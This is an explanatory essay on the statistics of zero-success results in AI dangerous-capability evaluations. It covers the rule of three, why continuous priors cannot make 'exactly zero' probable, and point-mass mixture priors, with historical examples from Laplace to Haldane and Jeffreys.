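# Priors and null hypotheses for claims that an AI model lacks a capability

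## What is being claimed when a model is said to lack a capability?

Before they release a large language model, AI developers test it for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen. In many of these tests, the model never succeeds. Someone then has to judge from these failures how probable it is that the model lacks the capability. Statisticians face the same problem in medicine, for example when a surgeon has not yet lost a patient or a drug has no recorded side effects. They call the claim that a quantity is exactly zero a null hypothesis. A person's prior is the probability they give to a claim before seeing the results, and it strongly affects how probable the claim looks after a run of failures.

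Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how such testing usually goes. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer holds back the release or adds safeguards. If it cannot, the developer infers, mostly without saying so, that the model is unlikely to be dangerous. "The model lacks this capability" can then mean any of four things:

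- The model scored zero on this test.
- Its success rate is below some stated threshold.
- Its success rate is exactly zero.
- People who use it do no better at the task than people who do not.

A score of zero on a test means that the model failed every attempt in that test. A claim that its success rate is below some threshold is about how often it would succeed if testing continued, and it allows for rare successes. A claim that the rate is exactly zero means that the model would fail every attempt, however many were made. It is doubtful whether this is true of any system that picks its words partly at random. A model can score zero even when its success rate is above the threshold, in which case both claims are false.

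Uplift, the improvement people get from using the model, is another separate matter. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno measures a model's danger by how much closer it moves a particular actor to a particular harm. A model may explain uranium enrichment perfectly and give no uplift to someone without centrifuges, or to an expert who already knew it all. Conversely, a model that never finishes a task alone can still help a person who picks up where it stopped. A claim about uplift also has to name the outcome. Musheno cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet, but also a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant effect on completing the work.

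### The success rate belongs to a set-up

The success rate θ (theta) is the probability that a given model, prompted and equipped in a stated way, succeeds at a stated task on one attempt. Its value changes when any part of this definition changes, including the rule for what counts as success.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, describes 250 trials in which the model tried to exploit known flaws in the browser Firefox. Its success rate depends on the scoring rule. Opus 5 built a full working exploit in 131 trials (52%) and made at least partial progress in 218 (87%). Another of the card's tests, ExploitGym, counts an exploit only if it uses the flaw that the testers supplied, so a model that breaks in through a different flaw gets no credit.

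Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, can matter far more than scoring. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. When Project Naptime put the same model into new scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Both 5% and 71% are correct values of θ for different set-ups, and an evaluator who tests only the weaker set-up misses the capability.

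Safeguards are part of the set-up too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two configurations. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so "This model cannot help with that" could be true of Fable 5.1 and false of Mythos 5.1.

A claim that one model lacks a capability is also weak evidence about the next model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can test an existing model directly but can only infer what a future one will do. A later model may have the capability soon afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated network attacks called cyber ranges. Until May 2026, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Then a newer checkpoint (saved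 version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. This was a month after the model's first launch, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The problem can arise even within a single release. Anthropic gave AISI an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 to test, so AISI's findings apply to the model on sale only if the two behave alike.

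### What zero in n attempts excludes

Suppose the set-up is fixed and evaluators make n independent attempts. Each one fails with probability 1 − θ, so the probability that all of them fail, which gives a zero result, is

(1 − θ)^n.

A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of failing thirty times in a row, while a model that succeeds one time in a hundred has about a 74% chance (0.99^30). Thirty straight failures are therefore fairly strong evidence against a success rate of 10% but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1%.

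The 95% upper bound is the success rate θ at which n attempts would have only a 5% probability of producing no successes, so (1 − θ)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Zero successes in 30 attempts is therefore still compatible with a success rate of roughly 10%.

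| Attempts, all failures | Probability of this if θ = 1% | Probability of this if θ = 10% | Exact 95% upper bound on θ | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 74% | 4% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 1% |

The rule became familiar through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits the 1983 article's example. An older contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans readable, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on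 a new agent covers 167 patients with no reactions. The rule gives an upper bound on the new agent's risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report gives almost no reason to prefer the new agent.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of keyhole operations that a complication missing from a series may still occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for people who pool medical studies, says readers should ask how many patients were in the study, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm. The formula leaves out the last question.

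The 95% means that if θ were above 3/n, a zero result would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that θ lies below 3/n, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

### Zeros in the system cards of 2026

The Opus 5 card, dated July 2026, reports several zeros and near-zeros, with denominators of varying quality. The clearest example is from ExploitBench, a test built on 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model must progress from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means running any program on the target. Anthropic counted 132 complete exploits for Claude Mythos 5, 99 for Opus 5, 2 for the older Opus 4.8 and 0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

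Sonnet 5 had no successes on the 41 flaws. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw and used two arms, one plain and one that prompted the model to keep trying if it gave up early. It is unclear whether the five trials are per arm or across both, so n is either 205 or 410, and the upper bound on Sonnet 5's success rate is about 1.5% or 0.7%. Even this tight bound does not distinguish Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8, because a model with the rate that Opus 4.8 showed, two successes in the whole run, would score zero about 13% of the time. The bound also applies only to the average over the 41 flaws. Sonnet 5 had five or ten attempts at each flaw, so its success rate on any one of them could be as high as 45% or 26% (see the table above). It also captured 31% of the intermediate steps that the benchmark scores, which an attacker with some skill might be able to use.

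In AISI's tests, reported in the same card, Opus 5 solved the range called "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. It did not solve "Cooling Tower" or "Doing Life", though it reached step 22 of 23 in "Doing Life", which no model has solved. The card doesn't give the number of attempts for either failure. If Opus 5 had ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", as Mythos Preview did, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all of them about 3% of the time. Ten failures would therefore be decent evidence that Opus 5's success rate there is below 30%, but poor evidence that it cannot do the task. AISI draws "no strong conclusion" about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems on its own, and notes that a larger budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) would probably improve performance.

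Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5 does not cross its CB-2 threshold rests partly on two runs of one exercise. A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The claim is about help to people, but Anthropic ran no uplift trials for Opus 5, on the ground that it does not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better. Further evidence that Mythos 5 is the stronger model tipped the judgement. This included a 24-hour protein-design exercise in which Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its only run, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed to deliver them in either of its two runs. Zero successes in two runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Anthropic also saw how the runs failed (the model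 got stuck checking its own work), but it concedes that it has not done these experiments at scale. For the lower CB-1 threshold, which concerns known weapons, Anthropic finds the question hard to settle and treats the model as having the capability.

None of these passages claims a success rate of exactly zero, but the ExploitBench table prints Sonnet 5's 0 without a bound, and a hurried reader will take it to mean that the true rate is zero. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* (2026), a hospital study, is more careful. It gives a 3/n upper bound on the rate of events that were never observed and adds that this does not establish a true rate of zero.

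### Prior odds, Bayes factors and the weight of a failure

Bayes' rule says how a prior should change when data come in. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after observing the data. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, and the Bayes factor is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by another's.

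A case from newborn screening illustrates the rule. The daughter of a statistician, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000, so the prior odds were 1 to 249,999. If the test always detects the disorder, the Bayes factor is 1 divided by the false-positive rate, the probability that a healthy baby tests positive. In *The First Positive* (2000), Smith, Winkler and Fryback compare two values for that rate. If it is 1 in 13,000, the Bayes factor is 13,000, the posterior odds are about 0.052, and the baby has the disorder with probability 4.9%. If it is exactly zero, as 0 false positives in 13,000 might suggest, the Bayes factor is infinite and the probability is 100%, whatever the prior was.

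The rule-of-three bound is also unsafe to use as an estimate. When Winkler and colleagues used 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate in the same calculation, they got 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% they got with their own best judgement of the rate. The bound tends to overstate the false-positive rate, which made the baby's risk look too low.

If θ is exactly zero for a model's capability, a success has probability zero. One genuine success therefore refutes the hypothesis that θ is zero in favour of the hypothesis that it is positive, whatever the prior, short of complete certainty that θ is zero. To guard against false successes, ExploitBench replays each exploit against several random memory layouts so that a model cannot pass by hard-coding a leaked address. One success shows only that θ is above zero in that set-up, not how far above.

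A failure has probability 1 if the success rate θ is zero and 1 − θ if it is not, so n failures multiply the odds in favour of zero by 1/(1 − θ)^n. After thirty failures, this factor is about a billion against a rate of 50%, 24 against 10%, 1.35 against 1% and 1.03 against 0.1%. Each failure is evidence that the capability is absent, but even thirty failures are very weak evidence against the small rates.

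In one fixed set-up, n failures in n attempts bound a model's success rate θ at about 3/n, so Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability is too strong for that case. But the bound covers only the set-up that the evaluators tried, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a better prompt, tool or round of training would have succeeded. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's failures on CyberSecEval 2 could bound its success rate only with that benchmark's scaffolding, and Project Naptime got a rate fourteen times as high from the same model.

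## Why can a continuous prior never make "exactly zero" probable?

An evaluator needs a prior for the model's success rate θ to turn a run of failures into a probability that the model lacks the capability. An obvious choice is a continuous prior, which spreads belief smoothly over all the rates from 0 to 1. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate alike. Like every continuous prior, it assigns probability zero to a success rate of exactly zero before the first test, and no number of failures can raise that probability.

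### The proof

A continuous prior is a curve, called a density, drawn over the possible values of θ. The probability that θ lies in some range is the area under the curve across that range. Under the uniform prior, θ has a 1% chance of lying below 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of lying below 0.000001. Every such range contains zero, so the probability that θ is exactly zero must be smaller than every positive number, and is therefore zero. This holds for any density, because a single point has no width and so no area above it.

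Suppose the model then fails n attempts. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 0 | n failures) = P(θ = 0) × P(n failures | θ = 0) / P(n failures).

A model with θ = 0 always fails, so the probability of n failures given θ = 0 is 1. Bayes' rule divides this by the probability of n failures averaged over the whole prior. That average shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, because any model with a success rate below 100% has some chance of failing n times in a row. Under the uniform prior the average is 1/(n + 1), so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability that θ = 0 by n + 1, which is 101 after a hundred failures and about a million after a million failures. But a continuous prior gives θ = 0 a probability of zero, so multiplying it by any finite number still gives zero.

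After 100 failures, the density at θ = 0 has risen from 1 to 101. This rise means that values near zero have become more probable, but the probability of exactly zero is still zero. The probability that θ is below one in a million is only about 0.01%, and it falls towards zero as the range narrows.

### Priors that pile up near zero

Even a prior density that is infinitely high at zero gives "exactly zero" no probability. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), so it is infinitely high at zero whenever a < 1. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. As Winkler and colleagues explain, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r) after r successes in n attempts.

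Beta(0.1, 1) has a density that grows without limit as θ approaches zero. Under this prior, the probability that θ is below x is x^0.1, which gives a 63% chance that θ is below one in a hundred, 25% that it is below one in a million and 10% that it is below one in ten billion. This probability falls slowly as x shrinks, but it still reaches zero at x = 0. Although the density is unbounded near zero, the total area under it is finite, and the area above the single point θ = 0 is zero.

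Failures are also weaker evidence under this prior. It assigns a 60% chance to 100 straight failures, so by Bayes' rule, seeing them multiplies the probability of any tiny range next to zero by only about 1.7.

Beta(0, 0) is not a probability distribution, because its density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the area under that curve is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and they accept one when the data turn it into a proper distribution. For Beta(0, 0), that takes at least one success and one failure. A zero result supplies only failures, so the updating rule gives Beta(0, n), whose density behaves like 1/θ near zero and still has infinite area under it. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the probability that θ is exactly zero, or any other probability.

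Winkler and colleagues list Beta(0, 0) among the common "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express no opinion. They also take Beta(a, a) and shrink a toward zero. With 167 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on θ falls from 1.8% to almost zero as a shrinks. In the limit, half of the prior probability sits on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, so a single failure rules out θ = 1 and makes it certain that the model can never succeed. This limit makes exactly zero probable only because it is no longer a continuous prior, and it puts far too much probability on the two endpoints.

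### What the uniform prior predicts

The problem is easier to see in predictions about future attempts. After n failures, the uniform prior gives the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of failing. This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. If the next attempt does fail, the count goes up by one and the same rule applies again. The probability that the next m attempts all fail is therefore

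(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

since each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it.

If a model has failed 100 times, a uniform prior on its success rate gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, that the next attempt fails. The probability that the next 101 attempts all fail is one half, and for the next 1,000 it is 101/1,101, or about 9.2%. As the number of further attempts grows, the probability that they all fail tends to zero. Someone who uses the uniform prior is therefore certain that the model will succeed eventually, and was certain of it before any testing.

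The same is true of every continuous prior. For any fixed success rate θ above zero, the chance that the next m attempts all fail approaches zero as m grows. Failures can continue forever only if θ = 0, so the overall probability of unbroken failure approaches the probability that θ is exactly zero.

Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, used the same numbers in 1847. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, quote his example, in which 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain. The odds are then 1,000 to 101 against all the remaining cases going the same way. De Morgan admitted that this was "at variance with all our notions".

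Laplace illustrated the rule of succession with the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) calculates that the same assumptions give a probability of only 0.56 that it will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. Laplace knew the example was artificial, and he immediately added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. De Morgan likewise called the rule's results minimum values, which other knowledge can raise. Both men were saying that confidence in an unbroken pattern comes from something other than counting cases. An evaluator who is confident that a model will never succeed also needs a reason besides the number of failures.

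### Broad's bag of counters

The philosopher C. D. Broad, in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918), made the difficulty prominent without using infinitely many cases. Imagine a bag of N counters. Someone draws n of them without putting any back, and all n are white. Broad assumed that every possible number of white counters, from 0 to N, was equally likely at the start. There are N + 1 such numbers, so "all the counters are white" begins with probability 1/(N + 1). The n white draws multiply this by n + 1, as they did in the uniform case above, and the result is

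(n + 1)/(N + 1).

If all m counters drawn from a bag of n are white, Broad's formula gives a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 1) that every counter in the bag is white. The probability that the next counter is white is (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of the bag. If 100 counters are drawn from a bag of 1,100 and all are white, the next is white with probability 99%, but all 1,100 are white with probability 9.2%.

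Broad then applied the same argument to crows instead of counters. People can observe only a tiny fraction of all the crows that have lived or will live, so the probability that all crows are black stays close to zero, no matter how many black ones they see. He concluded that counting favourable cases can never, by itself, make a general law probable.

Even this low figure is an upper bound, because it assumes that the observed cases are a fair sample of the whole. Broad compared real observers to someone reaching into a bag with a rigid partition inside that the hand cannot get past. Evaluators who try only the prompts they think of are in much the same position.

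Zabell traces the formula to the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, who derived it in 1799, before Broad. He also explains that the result should not be surprising, because treating all N + 1 mixtures as equally likely gives the general law a starting probability of only 1/(N + 1), and a law that starts out very improbable stays that way until someone has checked a good share of the cases. As N grows without limit, this starting probability goes to zero, which is its value under the continuous prior.

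### The reply from Wrinch and Jeffreys

The mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys answered Broad a year later in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919), arguing that the equal starting probabilities are rarely justified. Similar things tend to occur together, so a bag with only white balls or no white balls is more probable in advance than one with some particular mixture. Background knowledge also makes one extreme more probable than the other. Green balls are uncommon, so it would be absurd to think a bag as likely to hold only green balls as to hold no green ones.

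However, they agreed with Broad that experience alone cannot make a law without exceptions reasonably probable, and that "some further datum is required". Their example of a datum that might be enough was an existing belief that either every case has property A or every case has property B. Given that belief, a single case with A but without B shows that every case has A.

Historians differ over when the general remedy, giving the law a positive probability before any data come in, first appeared. Zabell credits the 1919 paper, which says that the extremes deserve extra probability but does not include a prior with a separate lump of probability on the law. Wagenmakers and colleagues credit the 1921 sequel, *On Certain Fundamental Principles of Scientific Inquiry*. MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability* lists that sequel and a third paper, from 1923, with the same title. Jeffreys later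 wrote that the low confidence produced by Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned the remedy into a specific formula.

De Morgan defended the opposite view in 1838. He wrote that no finite experience can give any probability to the claim that the future will match the past for ever. Zabell calls this reply "stonewalling". The reply has some force for AI models, since nobody will run one for ever, and there may be reasons to think that a language model's success rate is never exactly zero. But those reasons would have to come from how language models work. A uniform prior gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero whatever is being tested, even a pocket calculator asked to write an exploit, so this result is not evidence that a language model's success rate is above zero.

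### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice that nothing should have a prior probability of 0 unless it is logically impossible, or of 1 unless it is logically certain. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, gives the example of a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. Someone who starts out certain that this is impossible will remain certain, however many flips the drunk calls correctly.

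Log odds, the logarithm of the odds, show why evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that a probability of zero corresponds to infinite log odds (here, minus infinity). Evidence adds to the log odds. A hundred failures under the uniform prior add ln 101, or about 4.6, but the log odds remain minus infinity.

A continuous prior gives the null hypothesis that θ is exactly zero a probability of 0, and it gives "the model can sometimes succeed" a probability of 1. This is true even though the curve may be highest at θ = 0. Such a prior breaks Cromwell's rule. People usually break that rule openly, by declaring something impossible, but the user of a continuous prior never has to write down a zero. Zabell objects to calling the uniform prior neutral because it amounts to certainty that the general law is false. An evaluator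 who picks a uniform prior to let the data decide has ruled out θ = 0 before seeing any data.

Under a continuous prior, a probability of zero does not mean "impossible", because every exact value has probability zero, including the true one. Wrinch and Jeffreys knew this argument from Émile Borel. They thought that using the same number for impossible claims and very special ones would cause confusion, so they suggested infinitesimals, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Infinitesimals do not help the null hypothesis, because an infinitesimal probability multiplied by 101, or by a million, is still infinitesimal. This matters for θ = 0 because people seriously claim that a model cannot do something at all, whereas nobody believes in particular that θ is exactly 0.0137.

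### What a continuous prior can still do

A continuous prior can make it probable that θ lies below some small threshold ε, a claim statisticians call an interval null. Under the uniform prior, the probability of this claim after n failures is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). It reaches 95% after about 3/ε failures, which nearly matches the rule of three. Enough failures can therefore make the claim probable for any ε above zero, but the number needed grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

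How much 100 failures achieve depends on the prior:

| Prior | θ below 1%, before testing | θ below 1%, after 100 failures | Next 1,000 attempts all fail | Next million attempts all fail | θ exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 64% | 9% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6% | 84% | 30% | 1% | 0 |
| Beta(0.1, 1) | 63% | 98% | 79% | 40% | 0 |

With Beta(0.1, 1), a thousand more failures are likely, and even a million would not be very surprising. Much of that confidence comes from the prior.

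Winkler and colleagues built such a prior for the new contrast agent from actual knowledge. They set the expected risk to 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and judged the risk 95% likely to be below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits these judgements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), has infinite density at zero. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%, a far tighter limit than the rule of three's 1.8%. But it still gives zero probability to the claim that the agent never causes a reaction.

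A small upper limit is enough for many purposes. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought that seeing a great many black crows and no others justifies concluding that crows of other colours are a small fraction of the total. The two held that people infer no more than this in practice, since everyone knows that albinos occur.

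## How does a prior with a point mass at zero work?

A continuous prior gives zero probability to a success rate θ of exactly zero, so an evaluator who thinks a model may be wholly unable to do a task can use a mixture prior instead. This prior places a point mass, a positive probability π₀, on θ = 0. Its continuous part, a density f(θ), spreads the remaining 1 − π₀ over the rates above zero. An evaluator who sets π₀ = 0.1 gives a 10% probability to the claim that the model would fail every attempt, however many it made.

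### The formula

A model with θ = 0 fails n attempts with probability 1. A model with a particular rate above zero fails them all with probability (1 − θ)^n, and averaging this over the continuous part gives

M = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^n f(θ) dθ.

Bayes' rule weights the two cases by their prior probabilities, so

P(θ = 0 | n failures) = π₀ / (π₀ + (1 − π₀)M).

If the continuous part is uniform, M is 1/(n + 1), and the formula simplifies to

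P(θ = 0 | n failures) = (n + 1)π₀ / (nπ₀ + 1).

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is 1/M, which here is n + 1. A prior probability of 0.1 on zero is odds of 1 to 9. Thirty failures multiply these odds by 31, giving 31 to 9, or a probability of 77.5%.

| Failures, no successes | π₀ = 0.5 | π₀ = 0.1 | π₀ = 0.01 | π₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
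| 10 | 91.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 96.9% | 77.5% | 23.8% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 91.8% | 50.5% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.0% | 50.1% |

For any density f, M shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the probability that θ is zero rises towards 1 if π₀ is above zero. Reaching 95% takes 18 failures if π₀ is 0.5, 170 if it is 0.1 and 1,880 if it is 0.01.

The top row applies to Anthropic's protein-design exercise, in which an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed both of its runs. With only two runs, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. The probability that the snapshot could never have succeeded is 75% if π₀ = 0.5, but 3% if π₀ = 0.01.

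### Which rates the failures count against

The Bayes factor of n + 1 is large because the uniform continuous part of the prior puts most of its probability on large success rates, and failures are strong evidence against those. Thirty failures provide little evidence about small success rates, so the factor may seem to favor zero too strongly.

With π₀ = 0.5, a rate of exactly zero is only slightly more probable before testing than a rate above 10%, at odds of 10 to 9. After 100 failures, it is about 4.2 million times as probable. But against rates between zero and 0.1%, the odds on zero start at 1,000 to 1 and rise only to about 1,050 to 1. An evaluator who concludes that the rate is zero rather than one in several thousand is therefore relying almost entirely on the prior, not the test. If the continuous part of the prior is concentrated near zero, as Beta(0.1, 1) is, the test gives much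 weaker evidence for a rate of exactly zero.

### Forecasts that no longer collapse

After 100 failures, the uniform prior gave the next 1,000 attempts only a 9.2% chance of all failing. Under the mixture prior, all further attempts are certain to fail if θ is zero, and the old forecast applies if it is not. With π₀ = 0.5, the chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail is therefore

0.990 × 1 + 0.010 × 0.092 = 0.991.

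The table shows the position after 100 failures for several values of π₀, with a uniform continuous part throughout.

| π₀ | θ exactly zero | Next 1,000 attempts all fail | Next million attempts all fail | θ above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform prior alone) | 0 | 9.2% | 0.01% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 55.0% | 50.5% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 3.0% |
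| 0.5 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 0.36% |

In every row but the first, the chance of unbroken failure levels off well above zero as the number of attempts grows.

### Haldane's primroses

J. B. S. Haldane published this formula in *A Note on Inverse Probability* (1932), writing k for π₀. Statisticians remember the paper mainly for the improper prior Beta(0, 0), which now bears his name. Etz and Wagenmakers argue in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2017) that statisticians have largely missed the paper's mixture prior.

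Haldane began with a case where he could calculate the point mass by counting chromosomes. The primrose *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. The plant passes on such genes independently, so each seedling has exactly a 0.5 chance of being a "cross-over", meaning that it combines the two traits in a new way. The genes share a chromosome with probability 1/12, in which case they tend to be inherited together and the cross-over rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of his prior on a rate of exactly 0.5 and spread the other 1/12 evenly over the rates below 0.5.

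He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs. A rate of exactly 0.5 produces that count with a probability of about 0.0013%. Rates spread evenly below 0.5 produce it with an average probability of about 0.5%, which is about 385 times as high. The odds therefore move from 11 to 1 in favour of 0.5 to about 35 to 1 against it, and the probability in the point mass at 0.5 falls from 92% to 2.8%.

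Next, Haldane considered samples with no positive cases. His examples included the beliefs that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. Very large samples had turned up no exception to either. He thought the reasons for both beliefs were good but inconclusive, so he gave zero a prior probability that was "finite, though undeterminable". He could not get this probability by counting chromosomes, as he had before, and his formula gives results only for a chosen value of k.

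The hydrogen example turned out to be wrong almost at once. Around the start of 1932, the chemist Harold Urey and two colleagues announced that they had discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of about 2. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium.

### From Jeffreys's tests to "spike and slab"

Harold Jeffreys turned the point mass into a general method. In 1935 he published his first tests, which were for whether two populations contain some property in the same proportion. A claim that a model gives no uplift has the same form, since it means that two groups of people succeed equally often. Jeffreys put half the prior probability on the two proportions being equal and let them vary independently in the other half. In 1983 he named the significance test as his major contribution to statistics and described it as "putting half the probability into a constant being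 0" and spreading the rest. He acknowledged that Haldane had concentrated probability in this way before him. Etz and Wagenmakers credit Haldane with the first mixture prior to apply Wrinch and Jeffreys's idea.

Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, gives a test for any suggested value p of a chance. If the data are x successes and y failures, the Bayes factor for p, against a uniform spread over all values, is

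(x + y + 1)! / (x! y!) × p^x × (1 − p)^y.

Setting p and x to zero leaves y + 1, which is Haldane's factor for a run of failures. Support for other values of p builds up much more slowly. Nine straight failures give a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of zero, but Jeffreys needed 80 successes and 80 failures to get the same factor in favour of an even chance. This is because n straight failures confine θ to a range about 1/n wide, while n tosses of a fair coin confine the chance of heads only to a range proportional to 1/√n. The wider range leaves more rival values that fit the data about as well.

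Jeffreys thought that θ = 1 should also have a point mass, which the first failure would eliminate. If each extreme starts with a quarter of the probability and the rest is spread uniformly between them, a single failure raises the probability of θ = 0 to one half. Jeffreys called this "not unreasonable" for a generalisation from one instance, but evaluators of a capable model might well disagree.

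A mixture prior is now called a "spike and slab" prior, where the spike is the point mass and the slab is the continuous part. In *Bayesian inference for psychology, part IV*, Rouder, Haaf and Vandekerckhove (2018) credit the model to a 1988 paper by Mitchell and Beauchamp. Rouder et al. recommend a spike when "no effect" is a different kind of claim from "a small effect". They accept a slab alone for plain measurement, but say that anyone who uses one should not then draw conclusions about whether an effect exists.

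Some statisticians reject a point mass at zero. *Defining a credible interval is not always possible with "point-null" priors* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2023) quotes Gelman and Rubin's view that realistic priors in social science have no mass at zero. Rouder and colleagues describe a compromise, giving a lump of probability to a narrow range of values around zero.

Replacing the point mass at zero with a narrow range of rates near zero barely changes the test, but it greatly changes forecasts over many attempts. Suppose that half the prior probability is spread evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 0.01%, and the other half is uniform from 0 to 1. After 100 failures, the narrow range has 99.0% of the probability, just as the exact point did, because 100 attempts can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.01% from zero. The chance that the next 1,000 attempts all fail is 94%, compared with 99.1% for the exact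 point. The chance that the next million all fail is 1%, compared with 99.0%.

### Reading the two parts of the answer

The posterior consists of a probability that the capability is absent and a distribution for the success rate θ if it is present. With π₀ = 0.5, a uniform continuous part, and 100 failures with no successes, the probability of absence is 99.0%. If the capability is present, θ follows a Beta(1, 101) distribution, with a mean of about 1% and a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. Changing π₀ alters only the probability of absence. Evaluators who start with π₀ = 0.5 and π₀ = 0.01 will therefore reach different probabilities of absence (99.0% and 50.5%) but the same distribution for θ if the capability is present.

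Suppose that attempt 101 succeeds. The probability of absence drops to zero, whatever π₀ was. The posterior is now Beta(2, 101), with a mean of 1.9%, the same as the uniform prior would have given without a point mass. The two evaluators therefore agree completely. For the one who started from 0.5, the chance that the next attempt succeeds has risen from about 1 in 10,400 to about 1 in 50. Because a single success changes the estimate so much, the evaluators first need to make sure that it was genuine.

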